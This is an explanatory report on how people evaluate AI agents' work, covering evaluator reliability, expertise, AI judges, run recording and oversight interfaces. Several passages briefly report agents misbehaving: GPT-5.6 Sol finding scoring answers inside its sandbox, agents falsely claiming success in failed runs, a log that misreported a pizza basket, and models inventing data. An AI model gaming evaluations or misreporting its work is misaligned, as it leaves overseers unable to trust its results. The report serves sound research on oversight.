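Human judgements are unreliable partly because many errors turn out not to matter and it is unclear how to divide the blame. These causes lie in the work itself and have the best evidence from agent runs. The proposed psychological causes are plausible, but most of the measurements come from other settings.

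**Fatigue and attention.** In their pilot, Huang and colleagues saw people check the first several claims of a report carefully and then get worse as the session went on. They give no figures. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe "approval fatigue", in which users who must keep approving an agent's actions stop paying close attention to them. This position paper draws largely on users' own reports and on older automation research, including a well-known observation from 1983 that operators get less practice for handling failures as machines do more.

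*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) measured decline more directly, though on a very different task. Three students labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Over seven batches, their agreement fell from a kappa of 0.92 to 0.60 (using a version of kappa that treats every label as equally likely by chance). Two of the students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which the researchers read as a sign of working on autopilot. Speed was a poor warning sign because the students sped up most between the first and second batches, well before agreement dropped sharply.

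It is unclear how far this applies to evaluating agents. Labelling a tweet took the students seconds, while an evaluator who spends 40 minutes on a run might judge only ten in a day. The evaluator repeats the task less but has far more to keep in mind, and may tire within a single run rather than over many.

**Evaluators' standards can shift during review.** An evaluator might pass nine spreadsheets, notice in the tenth that the agent has typed in values instead of calculating them, and start failing spreadsheets for it. The first nine would then have been judged by a looser standard. The tweet study is consistent with such drift: kappa was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of one another, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But the later batches were also more spread out and fell near tests and the end of term, so tiredness and distraction could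 produce the same pattern. Students working at the same time may also have conferred, although the software hid their answers from one another.

The one relevant measurement from agent work is more reassuring. About a month after the audits, Huang's experts judged the ordinary claims again and gave the same verdict 92.7% of the time. They could see all the agents' verdicts and reasoning when they did so, which probably helped them stay consistent.

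Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers assumed that a coding agent would follow its plan and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save time and often work, but they fail when the agent departs from its plan or the tests don't cover the broken code.

In the first DeepFact audit, the agent's persuasive but wrong explanations changed experts' minds on 4 of the 23 claims where the expert had been right and the agent wrong. That rate, about one in six, is a rough estimate. The experts had already studied the claims and formed their own views, so over-reliance on AI advice could be more common among people who read the agent's explanation first.

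## What expertise do evaluators need?

In the DeepFact study, published specialists working alone got only 60.8% of the hidden claims right. Subject knowledge helps, but evaluators of agent work also need to know what a professional would expect, how agents fail and how to apply a standard consistently, and few people are good at all of these.

### Four kinds of competence

In the factory task, each kind of competence would help with a different sort of mistake.

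| Competence | What the evaluator knows | A mistake it would catch or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Subject knowledge | How accounts, tax and loans work | The spreadsheet subtracts depreciation as if it were a cash payment, so the company seems to have less cash than it does |
| Professional standard | What a board needs in order to decide | The slides recommend building the factory but don't show what happens if sales fall |
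| How agents fail | Where AI work tends to go wrong | The memo cites a builder's quotation that isn't in the folder |
| Consistent use of a rubric | How strictly to apply each criterion | The evaluator passes one run with an unsourced building cost and fails another for the same fault |

An accountant would probably spot the depreciation error quickly but might trust the quotation, since a human colleague who cites a price has usually seen a quotation. Someone who works with agents every day might check the quotation first and miss the depreciation error. In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that Gemini and Grok frequently promised deliverables but failed to provide them, and that every model sometimes made up data. Years of reviewing junior colleagues' work don't necessarily prepare a professional to catch these failures.

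The professional standard covers appearance as well as correctness. GPT-5 lost to the human professionals mainly because of formatting errors, and over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares. Prompting it to check its work thoroughly, including how each page looked, removed the squares and raised its win rate by five percentage points. Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on appearance and GPT-5 on accuracy. An expert's overall preference combines appearance and accuracy, so an evaluator who knows what a good board deck looks like but knows little about finance may prefer the better-looking of two decks without noticing that both are wrong.

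Consistency is probably the easiest of the four to teach, and it doesn't always require a specialist. GDPval's experts had to complete training and pass a quiz. When the team reviewed the tasks, a generalist first checked that each one met the project's requirements, and then someone from the occupation judged whether it was realistic.

### GDPval's experts and how far they agreed

GDPval covers 44 mostly digital occupations in nine sectors of the US economy. Its task writers needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and had 14 on average. They went through a video interview and a background check, and OpenAI accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. The writers based the 1,320 tasks on their own work, and each task received an average of five human reviews.

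Experts from each task's occupation graded work on the 220 tasks that OpenAI released publicly. They ranked the deliverables blind and explained their choices. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded each attempt, for a total of 1,980 gradings per model.

Expert review is expensive. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that the average review takes 109 minutes and costs $86. At that price, grading one model would cost about $170,000. The real cost could be lower, since experts sometimes ranked several deliverables at once and may have got faster with practice. It could be higher, because the $86 assumes median US wages and these experts were unusually experienced.

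To measure agreement, the researchers gave each judgement a score: 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two experts is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Agreement is therefore 0 if they make opposite choices and 0.5 if only one of them calls a tie.

On average, the experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. Two people choosing winners by coin toss would agree 50% of the time, so the experts achieved about two-fifths of the possible agreement beyond chance. They agreed more about weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's, but some of that higher agreement is also due to chance. Experts preferred GPT-4o's work only 12.5% of the time, and two people picking it at random at that rate would agree about 78% of the time, ignoring ties.

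Experts can disagree without either being mistaken. One lawyer may prefer a short memo with a clear recommendation, and another may want every risk listed. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost to a human's. In 23% of the ratings, the experts judged GPT-5's version better. They most often rated its work acceptable but weaker. In about 29% of the ratings, they judged it bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% for catastrophic. A win rate doesn't show these differences, because it counts a loss over an ugly slide the same as a loss over a dangerous error.

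The team also trained an automated grader, which ran on GPT-5 and agreed with the experts 66% of the time. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, so if chance agreement is 50%, the grader achieved about three-quarters of their agreement beyond chance. The 66% figure excludes 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader often couldn't grade or was less likely to grade reliably, some of which needed internet access or software it couldn't run. The grader agreed with the experts less often on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, possibly because models tend to favour their own responses. Patwardhan and colleagues recommended human experts as the main method and did not consider the grader a full substitute.

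### How GDPval is graded now

Those results are from 2025, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons with professionals. By April 2026, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9%. OpenAI did not say who graded the work.

When two experts agree 71% of the time, comparisons with a human professional may no longer separate strong models well. Suppose one deliverable in each comparison is better, and each expert independently has the same chance of picking it. That chance must be about 82% for two experts to agree 71% of the time, so a model whose work was always better than the professional's would win only about 82% of comparisons. This estimate is rough because it ignores ties and assumes that every comparison is equally hard, but inconsistent grading could hide further progress.

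The results table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (July 2026) uses a different measure, GDPval-AA, which is run on the same 220 public tasks by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. According to the company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, an AI judge receives the request, the reference files and two models' anonymous submissions, then decides which submission is better. For each comparison, the company picks one of three judges, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

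The results become Elo ratings, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 ranked first with 1866. On the usual Elo scale, this gap means the judges would prefer Claude Opus 5.5's work to the DeepSeek model's about four times in five.

Artificial Analysis has thus changed both what models' outputs are compared with and who compares them. Patwardhan and colleagues had already suggested that stronger models could eventually replace human work as the baseline. With models as the baseline, scores can keep rising as models improve, without reaching a maximum, but they no longer show directly whether a model's work is as good as a professional's.

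According to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*, an earlier version, released in June, tied its scores to human work by setting the professionals' deliverables at about 1000. OpenAI lists GPT-5.5 at 1,494 on that version, which implies that the AI judges would prefer its work to a professional's about 94% of the time. That is well above the 84.9% of wins and ties that OpenAI reported in April. The agents may have had different tools and settings in the two tests, but AI judges may also be more generous to AI work than people are.

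Replacing human experts with an AI judge is harder to defend when the aim is to measure professional quality. A human expert can recognise work that a client would reject for reasons nobody has written down, and a competing company's model doesn't supply that judgement. An AI judge is much cheaper and can compare new models within days, but its grades need to be checked against human experts' grades.

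Some evidence suggests that model rankings from pairwise comparisons may be reliable. *Correct Looks Better* (Remeli and Hardt, 2026) found that they agree strongly with accuracy rankings on tests that have known answers. But most of GDPval's slide decks and care plans don't have one correct answer, and even a perfect ranking doesn't show whether the top model's care plan is safe for a hospital to use.

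### Why expertise is hard to pool

Evaluating a single deliverable can require several specialists. Suppose the loan contract in the factory folder limits the company's debt to three times its annual earnings, and excludes one-off gains from earnings. The agent's spreadsheet counts the profit from selling a warehouse as earnings, which hides a breach of the limit. A lawyer would know about the exclusion but might accept the earnings figure, while an accountant would notice the warehouse sale but might not know that the contract excludes it. To find the breach, they have to talk to each other, or one of them has to understand both documents.

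Adding evaluators and taking a majority vote can make an evaluation less accurate. Suppose a tax specialist is right about a tax question 90% of the time, while two other finance professionals are each right 55% of the time. If all three judge independently, the majority is right only about 75% of the time, because the two non-specialists can outvote the specialist.

Non-specialists may also stop judging independently. In the DeepFact pilot, second evaluators deferred to the first on topics slightly outside their own speciality. A job title doesn't guarantee the right expertise. GDPval matched graders to tasks by occupation, but one occupation can contain many specialities. According to Artificial Analysis, a legal benchmark by Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, divides its 120 private tasks among 24 practice areas. An experienced divorce lawyer may be little better than an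 educated layperson at judging a merger agreement.

Real work often needs local knowledge too. GDPval left out tasks that depend on extensive unwritten knowledge, proprietary software or communication with other people, and graders considered 89% of its tasks well specified. For the factory task, the best evaluator of the sales forecast might be the company's sales manager, who knows that its largest customer is about to leave. An outside expert couldn't learn that from the folder if nobody had written it down.

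### From crowd workers to paid professionals

Early human feedback required very little expertise. In 2017, contractors who compared clips of simulated robots needed only a sentence or two of instructions. AI companies now hire lawyers, doctors and bankers to evaluate legal memos, medical advice and financial models.

Much of this hiring goes through specialist companies. One of the largest is Mercor, which also produced the APEX-Agents benchmark. The investment-research firm Sacra estimates in *Mercor* that the company's annualised gross revenue (a recent rate projected over a full year) reached $3 billion at the end of October 2026, up from $760 million at the end of 2025. Sacra puts Mercor's actual gross revenue in the first half of 2026 at $614 million, about 70% more than in all of 2025.

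Gross revenue includes the 60–70% that Mercor pays its contractors, which would be roughly $370 million to $430 million for the half-year. Average pay was above $85 an hour in earlier disclosures, nearly twice the $47 an hour implied by GDPval's cost estimate. At $85 an hour, the payments would cover 4.3 to 5.1 million hours of work, or only about six hours a week for each of the roughly 30,000 contractors Sacra describes as active each week. Many of these experts therefore probably do the work alongside another job. The calculation is approximate because the figures come from different dates.

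These estimates show how much AI companies are willing to pay for professional knowledge, but they don't measure the size of the market for evaluators. Mercor's contractors also write tasks, produce training examples and do other work for AI companies, and Mercor has several large competitors, including Scale AI and Surge AI.

Hiring on this scale makes it harder to know who the evaluators are. Mercor screens applicants with 20-minute video interviews that an AI system conducts and assesses. Sacra cites Forbes reporting that suspected North Korean contractors had got into Mercor's network of experts. A benchmark that advertises expert grading depends on such screening, and someone who passes an interview as a lawyer may still know little about the particular contract they have to assess.

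### Does automated grading increase the demand for experts?

Some people argue that AI judges will create more work for experts, because experts have to calibrate them. Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026), in *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, advise against trusting an AI judge until its agreement with human experts reaches a kappa of at least 0.6 on at least 100 labelled examples. They take these thresholds from earlier work and don't test them.

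Calibrating a judge this way takes much less expert time than grading everything by hand. At GDPval's 109 minutes per review, labelling 100 examples would take about 180 hours, while the 1,980 gradings for a single model would take about 3,600 hours. Once the judge is calibrated, developers can also use it on many models.

The saving is smaller if each occupation needs its own 100 examples, since a judge that grades nursing tasks accurately may not do so for property management. For 44 occupations, calibration would take about 8,000 hours, which is more than grading two models by hand, so automated grading would save time from the third model onwards. Grading the top 15 entries on the November leaderboard by hand would take about 54,000 hours, so developers could calibrate the judge six times and still save time.

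Calibration therefore raises the demand for experts only if automated grading leads to far more evaluation than anyone would otherwise have paid for. That could happen if companies that could never afford expert grading build AI judges for their own agents. Each judge would need some expert labels, and new ones when the judge, the agents or the type of work changed. But companies can also skip calibration, and those that can't afford experts have the strongest reason to.

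Mercor's estimated annualised revenue roughly quadrupled in the ten months in which OpenAI's published results moved from GDPval to its AI-judged version, so automated grading has not stopped AI companies from hiring experts. However, Sacra attributes the growth to purchases of expertise for training and developing models and doesn't say how much was spent on calibrating judges, so the growth doesn't settle what expertise evaluators need.

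In the legal benchmark, experts helped shape the scoring rules but don't grade each model. Human experts in Harvey's studies said that invented facts were a main reason for preferring one otherwise thorough response over another. Artificial Analysis and Harvey then changed the automated scoring so that a task gets zero if the work contains even one serious invention, however well it does on the rubric. The automated check doesn't cover legal accuracy, including citations of cases and statutes, so a lawyer still has to check those before relying on the work.

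## What records and tools do evaluators need?

Even experts can judge only what they are shown. A lawyer reading the factory memo can't tell whether the agent opened the loan contracts unless software recorded it, and a record of 180 tool calls is of little use if the lawyer can't find the right one. The table lists the records and tools evaluators need to review a run and, for each, gives a question about the factory task that they couldn't answer without it.

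| Record or tool | What the evaluator can't determine without it |
|---|---|
| Isolated environment | Whether this run changed a file, or an earlier run or another user did |
| Log of each action and its result | Whether the agent opened the loan contracts, and what text it got back |
| Snapshots of files and databases | Whether last year's budget was in the folder when the run began |
| Storage of the original record | Whether an earlier evaluator's verdict on the run was right |
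| Common format | Whether 180 steps by this agent represent more work than 90 by another |
| Viewer for each file type | Whether the spreadsheet calculates the cash forecast or the agent typed it in |
| Form that ties judgements to evidence | Whether two evaluators who disagree were looking at the same step |

### Recording the run

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 300 agent tasks, describes a fairly complete way of recording a run. Each run starts in a fresh sandbox, an isolated computing environment that holds only the files the task needs. If the task involves email or a customer database, the agent uses imitation services that run outside the sandbox. An email to the wrong person therefore reaches no one, and nothing left over from an earlier run can affect the result. Scoring scripts and reference answers enter the sandbox only after the agent has finished,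 so it can't do what GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's test and find the answers there.

The researchers keep the execution trace outside the sandbox, where the agent can't see it. Each imitation service logs the requests it receives, and a snapshot at the end preserves the files the agent produced and the results of any checks. The service logs don't depend on the agent's account of what it did. *Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) follows the same principle and also takes a snapshot before the run. If last year's budget is missing from the factory folder at the end, the evaluator needs the earlier snapshot to know it was ever there. The log may not show the deletion, because an agent can delete a file through a script that the log lists only by name.

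A log can also leave out part of a step. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes each step by its type, input, output, time and context, such as whether anyone had approved it. It treats a log entry as a partial observation of the step, so evaluators can recover only the parts that some entry preserved. Suppose the log shows that the agent searched for the current interest rate but omits the results. If the rate in the spreadsheet is wrong, the evaluator can't tell whether the agent misread the source or the source was wrong.

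*EnvOS* (2026), a system for auditing agents that use computers, keeps separate records of whether a website served a page and whether the model received it. In the factory task, the file system might send all 90 pages of a loan contract while the agent's software passes only the first 20 to the model. An evaluator who had only the file system's log would blame the agent for ignoring a limit on page 60. EnvOS therefore checks first whether a run was valid, and assesses the agent only if it was. A record that the model received page 60 still wouldn't show that the model used the information.

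Stored records need checking too. Before annotating one set of web-browsing runs, *When to Intervene?* (2026) checked 300 records for missing fields and for steps that didn't line up, and kept 291. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026), a tool for reviewing agents' work, copies the agent's transcript unchanged and links everything built on top of it back to the original. It also lists any lines that its software couldn't interpret. A reviewer who doubts the processed version can then find out whether the agent or the recording software made the mistake.

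A fuller record doesn't guarantee a better judgement, however. Ye and colleagues gave an AI judge the transcripts of more than 2,000 runs, including every tool call and the code for the scoring rules, but not the service logs or final snapshots. The judge missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the researchers' own system found. Two doctoral students then reviewed the disputed cases with all the evidence, without knowing which system had flagged each one, and confirmed all 12 violations. When the researchers gave the judge the service logs as well, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms.

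The researchers' system had found these violations with a simple program that checks tool calls and log entries against a list of forbidden actions. In one task, the agent has to notify "Manager Zhang", but the contact list contains three people called Zhang, and emailing any of them without asking first breaks a rule. The experiment tested only an AI judge, but a person scrolling through the same logs could easily miss the same entries. When a rule is this exact, it makes sense for a program to apply it and show the evaluator the results. But the program covers only the rules that someone thought to write. The students found a problem in two of 50 sampled cases that both systems had cleared.

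### From a raw record to a judgement

Agents built with different software leave records in different formats. As of July 2025, vendors didn't agree on what a "trace" was, according to hamel.dev's *evals faq*, a guide for people who build AI products. One product might count each call to a model as a step, while another counts a whole sub-task. Wattamwar and colleagues propose a standard interface for any agent to expose its output and tool calls. They have connected it to four popular frameworks for building agents, but they haven't tested whether it improves evaluation. The interface also relies on the agent's own software to report the tool calls, so the record is weaker evidence than a log kept by a separate service.

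The evaluator needs to see each file as its user would, and sometimes in more detail. The typed-in numbers that Lau and colleagues found in banking spreadsheets are obvious only in a viewer that shows formulas. The black squares in GPT-5's PDFs appear only when software displays the finished page. Kim and colleagues let reviewers open code changes, tables, plots and terminal output from the record of the action that produced them, so they don't have to search for the right version of a file.

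Finally, evaluators need somewhere to record a judgement next to the evidence for it. *TraceView* (2026), a tool for labelling the runs of agents that repair programs, can show a test result beside the agent's next thought. The annotator then decides whether the result informed the thought, had no influence on it or was misinterpreted. The evaluation screen in *Just Do It!?* (2025), a study of agents that pursue a goal regardless of whether it is sensible or safe, shows the task, every step and the screenshots together, along with an explanation of the fault to look for. The explanation probably makes annotation quicker, but it also primes annotators to find that fault.

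### Annotrace: labelling individual steps

Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026), in *Annotrace*, combine several of these functions in one tool. They argue that researchers who study agent failures keep building and discarding their own labelling software because products that record agents' runs don't support structured labelling and general annotation tools are designed for documents. Label Studio's *Templates and Tutorials for Evaluating Agentic AI Traces* now adapts one of those general tools to agent records, which narrows the gap somewhat.

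One of their examples shows why someone might want to label each step of a successful run. A coordinating agent was using two worker agents to answer a trivia question. It asked a worker to name notable American character actors and got Charlie Chaplin after four rounds of searching. It asked again and got Marlon Brando after four more. A more specific question then produced the right name, Bill McCutcheon. When the coordinator asked a worker to confirm that McCutcheon was an actor, the worker identified him in its reasoning as a software engineer but still answered "yes". Because the final answer was correct, an outcome evaluation would record a success and miss both the eight wasted rounds and the meaningless confirmation.

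Annotrace works as follows:

1. The user loads a record in any of six formats. The software recognises the format from a marker that no other format uses.
2. It converts the record into an ordered list of steps, with the work of a sub-agent indented under the step that launched it. If a worker's thinking, searches and answers are all in one block of text, the software splits them into separate cycles. It leaves the larger step unselected so that nobody labels the same work twice.
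3. The user writes the questions and possible answers. A question can apply only to certain kinds of step, such as tool calls, or appear only after a particular earlier answer. For example, "What went wrong?" might appear only if the annotator has marked the step as critical.
4. An AI model can read ten randomly chosen runs and suggest up to three questions, with up to four answers each. The user can edit or reject them.
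5. The model can also answer the questions before the human annotator does. Annotrace records who gave each answer, and a model's suggestion never overwrites a person's decision.
6. The software compares any two sets of answers and reports raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and the steps on which they differ.

The evaluation of Annotrace is very limited. On 40 runs that other researchers had already divided by hand, the software found the same 235 units, which shows that it can split up one kind of record correctly. Two AI models also labelled the same six runs and agreed on 91% of 22 answers, with a kappa of 0.82. If they had differed on two more answers, agreement would have fallen to 82%. The researchers report no study with human annotators, so it is unknown whether people label steps faster or more accurately with Annotrace than with a spreadsheet, or how often they simply accept the model's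 first answer.

### Finding information in a run

Two studies tested whether a better display helps people find things in a record. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) built VibeTrace, which draws a coding agent's run as a branching diagram and marks failed actions in red. Twenty participants answered ten multiple-choice questions about excerpts from real runs, five with VibeTrace and five with the agent's ordinary terminal output. They got 95% right with VibeTrace, averaging 44 seconds per question, and 76% right with the terminal output, averaging 100 seconds.

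In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) had eight participants look up facts about two long research runs. Their interface has separate views of the agent's activity, the time it spent, its files and its terminal commands. Participants took 90 seconds per question with this interface and 145 seconds with an existing dashboard. They saved the most time on questions about the files the agent had produced. Accuracy was 93% with the interface and 80% with the dashboard, although one score of 50% lowered the dashboard's average.

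These improvements are substantial, and evaluators do spend time looking things up. But each question told participants what to look for, whereas an evaluator often doesn't know whether there is an error. A red mark also appears only when an action fails visibly, such as by returning an error message. No red mark would appear if an agent read the loan contract successfully and then ignored the borrowing limit.

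### Three studies of people checking an agent

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied the harder problem of deciding whether an agent's result is right. The team, mostly at Microsoft Research, ran three studies with 12 participants each. All participants worked at a large technology company and had some experience with agents. The agent was part of Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web, runs code and handles files. Its display lists the agent's plan, describes every action, summarises groups of actions and stores screenshots.

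#### Working with the agent

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time and could correct the agent or change its plan. The final results were wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to add a pizza to an online basket, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to calculate a family's savings from annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. These counts exclude attempts that ran out of time or hit technical problems.

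In the failed pizza attempt, the participant had also ordered garlic puffs and fries. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket in the browser contained two.

The aquarium errors were harder to notice. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. Ticket prices also varied by day, and the agent assumed the family lived outside Washington state, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants noticed that assumption, one because the system asked about it and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

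The study is useful mainly for showing how errors go unnoticed. Many participants looked mostly at the final answer and examined the steps only if something seemed odd, so a plausible estimate of a ticket price gave them no reason to look further. The results don't give a general error rate for people supervising agents, because the researchers chose tasks that sometimes caused errors and had no comparison group using a different display. A wrong result could also mean that the participant saw the problem but couldn't get the agent to fix it.

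#### Three kinds of summary

For the second study, the researchers replaced the long list of actions with shorter summaries, though participants could still open the full record. Eight of the 12 participants had taken part in the first study. They saw completed tasks and had to say whether the answer was correct, incorrect or impossible to confirm. Each participant used three kinds of summary:

- The flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order, and clicking on an action opened the relevant screenshots.
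- The citation summary explained the answer in a short text, with underlined phrases that linked to screenshots.
- The specification summary listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. It also listed the agent's assumptions, such as that a family buying a museum membership didn't want to bring guests.

| Summary | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
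|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The specification summary did best but took the longest, partly because people using it went back to the full record more often. The comparison is weak because each design had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The gap between 39% and 65% is about six judgements out of 23, and easier tasks could explain it.

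Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent had gone about the task sensibly. One wrote that "the steps it followed from the plan seem logical". A flowchart encourages this reasoning because it shows that the agent visited the right website and looked up the price, but not that it read the wrong row of the table.

#### A new interface

The third study tested an interface that combined the full record with a specification summary. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had left it unresolved, or a red cross if the agent had contradicted it. Participants could click on a requirement or assumption to see the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original display, and half the answers in each set were wrong. They had about five minutes per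 answer.

| Measure | Original display | New interface | Hedges' g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Time taken when participants found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds | −0.65 |
| Confidence when participants missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 |

Participants found errors about 40 seconds faster with the new interface, but their accuracy barely changed. When they missed an error, they were more confident in their wrong judgement.

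Accuracy rose by only two judgements, from 35 of 48 to 37 of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the entire gain came from accepting two more correct answers than with the original display.

### What Hedges' g and 12 participants can show

Hedges' g expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations, which measure how much individual results vary:

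g = correction × (average with new interface − average with original display) / standard deviation

The correction is a factor slightly below 1 that offsets the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences. For the time taken to find an error, the difference is −41 seconds and the standard deviation is about 62 seconds. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives about −0.67, and multiplying by a correction of 0.97 gives −0.65. If the times follow a bell curve, about 74% of those with the new interface would be shorter than the average with the original display. By convention, researchers call 0.2 a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, whatever the sign.

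Because g puts effects measured in seconds, percentages and confidence ratings on the same scale, readers can compare them. But it doesn't show whether an effect matters in practice or how certain the estimate is. To judge certainty, readers need the confidence interval, which is the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

The 95% interval for accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the new interface could make people moderately worse at judging answers or much better. The study doesn't show that the interface has no effect on accuracy. The interval for the time taken to find an error extends to 0.12, so the true effect could be zero or a slight slowdown. The speed-up also applies only to errors that people found. Over all judgements, the effect on time was −0.29, a speed-up of about 12 seconds.

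The increase in confidence among people who missed errors has the strongest statistical support of the three, but its interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88. The estimate is based on only 11 missed errors with each display. Some participants probably missed more than one error, so the interval may be too narrow.

Settling the question of accuracy would take a much larger study. If separate groups used the two displays, each group would need about 485 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.18. Having everyone use both displays, as in this study, lowers the number needed, but 12 is still far too few. Small studies are better for finding the kinds of mistakes people make. One participant was enough to show that someone can read a false log entry and believe it, and designers can act on that without knowing how often it happens.

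### Too much detail or too little

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe a dilemma that appears in all three studies. A full list of steps contains the evidence of an error but is so long that people stop reading it. A summary is short enough to read but may leave out the faulty step. In the factory task, "the agent built a cash forecast from the accounts and loan contracts" would be a true summary even if the agent had entered a loan of £2.5 million as £25 million at step 94.

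Participants in the second study liked Magentic-UI's full record least of the four displays. But eight of them also ranked the displays by how well they would support checking, and the full record got the best average rank because of its detail.

The researchers designed the new interface to keep the detail and make it easier to navigate. Participants appreciated the links, but many still found the amount of material overwhelming and the interface hard to learn. The green ticks may also have created false confidence. The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and followed the agent's account even where it was wrong, so a requirement got a tick if the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. They did this to imitate a real system, which would have to generate the summary automatically and might add its own mistakes.

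Software developers seem to recognise this risk. Yan and colleagues interviewed 12, who questioned the reliability of agents' summaries and preferred displays based on the agent's observable actions.

Kim and colleagues' LEDGER gives reviewers another way to read the record, starting from the agent's conclusions. A reviewer picks a claim, such as "the company can afford the factory", and follows links to the table that supports it, the calculation that produced the table and any check that the agent ran on it. The reviewer can ignore most of the 180 steps and still read the relevant ones in full. However, an AI model matches steps to claims, so a link can be wrong or missing. Kim and colleagues demonstrate the tool on two examples but don't measure whether it helps people find errors.

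Both lists and summaries also tend to leave out what the agent didn't do. Participants in the third study worried that the agent had missed better sources, and one said they could check individual facts but not whether the search was complete. The list of assumptions helps a little, because it points to choices the agent could have made differently. But an agent that never opened the loan contracts won't list their contents among its assumptions. To reveal that gap, the display would have to show which files the agent left unopened. Software can identify them by comparing the log with a snapshot of the folder.

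The same kind of comparison would have caught the pizza error. The agent reported three items but the basket held two, and a program could have shown the evaluator both numbers. The evaluator wouldn't have had to read any of the steps, but somebody would have had to decide beforehand to check the basket.

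## Should evaluators judge the result or the steps?

Outcome evaluation checks the result, for example by looking at what an agent ordering pizza put in the basket. Process evaluation checks the steps by reading the agent's log. Checking the result usually takes less work and is often more trustworthy than the agent's own account, but some faults never show up in the result.

### The case for judging the result

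An evaluator of the flight-booking agent in Anthropic's guide should check the airline's database for the booking, because agents often say they have done things they haven't. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied 9,876 runs on tau2-bench, a benchmark in which agents handle requests from simulated customers. In 45% of the failed airline runs and 47% of the failed retail runs, the agent's last message claimed success. The figure was 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can check whether a repair worked, although the telecom tasks also differ in other ways. Advani identified the false claims by searching for phrases such as "successfully", and people agreed with 91.5% of the labels in a sample of 200.

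Once written, a final-state check takes almost no effort to run and returns the same result every time. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which tests coding agents on a networked game engine, regraded all 1,210 of its submissions and reproduced every verdict. The grading is therefore consistent but not necessarily correct, because a faulty test can produce the same wrong verdict every time.

Judging the result also lets the agent choose its own steps. An evaluator with a list of expected steps might mark down an agent that skipped a search because it already had the flight number. An agent can also follow the rules and still fail to complete the task. *Agent Skills Under Change* (2026) reports one set of 44 runs in which agents had to follow a revised policy. The monitor detected no forbidden attempt in 28 of those runs, but only 10 of the 28 completed the task.

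### When the check rejects good work

A final-state check compares the result with the one the check's author expected, so it can reject a good answer that the author didn't think of. Anthropic describes a tau2-bench task in which Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy and got the customer a better solution than the expected one, but the benchmark marked it as a failure.

In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) reviewed 150 runs that five benchmarks of web and desktop work had scored as failures. They concluded that 23 of these verdicts (15.3%) were wrong. In 16 of the 23 cases, the agent had done the task. For example, one agent correctly listed five book recommendations, but the automatic comparison didn't accept its answer. In the other seven, the agent didn't have a fair chance to succeed. One task, for instance, asked for the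 battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery.

If those 16 cases are typical, about 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures are really successes, and an agent that scored 50% should have scored about 55%. The estimate is rough. Two AI models labelled every run, and two groups of people separately reviewed 104 of them, including all 74 on which the models disagreed. On those 104 runs, the models and groups each considered between 7.7% and 20.2% of the verdicts wrong.

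The reviewers needed the steps to find the errors. Without screenshots, one of the AI models identified 8 wrongly rejected runs instead of 14, and the other identified 6 instead of 10. For *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark of physics research, the experts who contributed the tasks read the runs and explained each failure, and a second team checked their explanations. They found that the benchmark had wrongly failed 9 of 168 runs. So even a benchmark that grades only results needs people to read some runs, at least to check the grading.

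Sometimes the rules allow more than one answer. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) identified seven airline tasks in which the policy was ambiguous and the expected action was only one of several defensible ones. The benchmark's next release, τ³-bench, revised 29 of the 50 airline tasks, including all seven. The revisions changed the customers' instructions or the expected actions but not the ambiguous policy, so new tasks could have the same problem.

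### When the check accepts bad work

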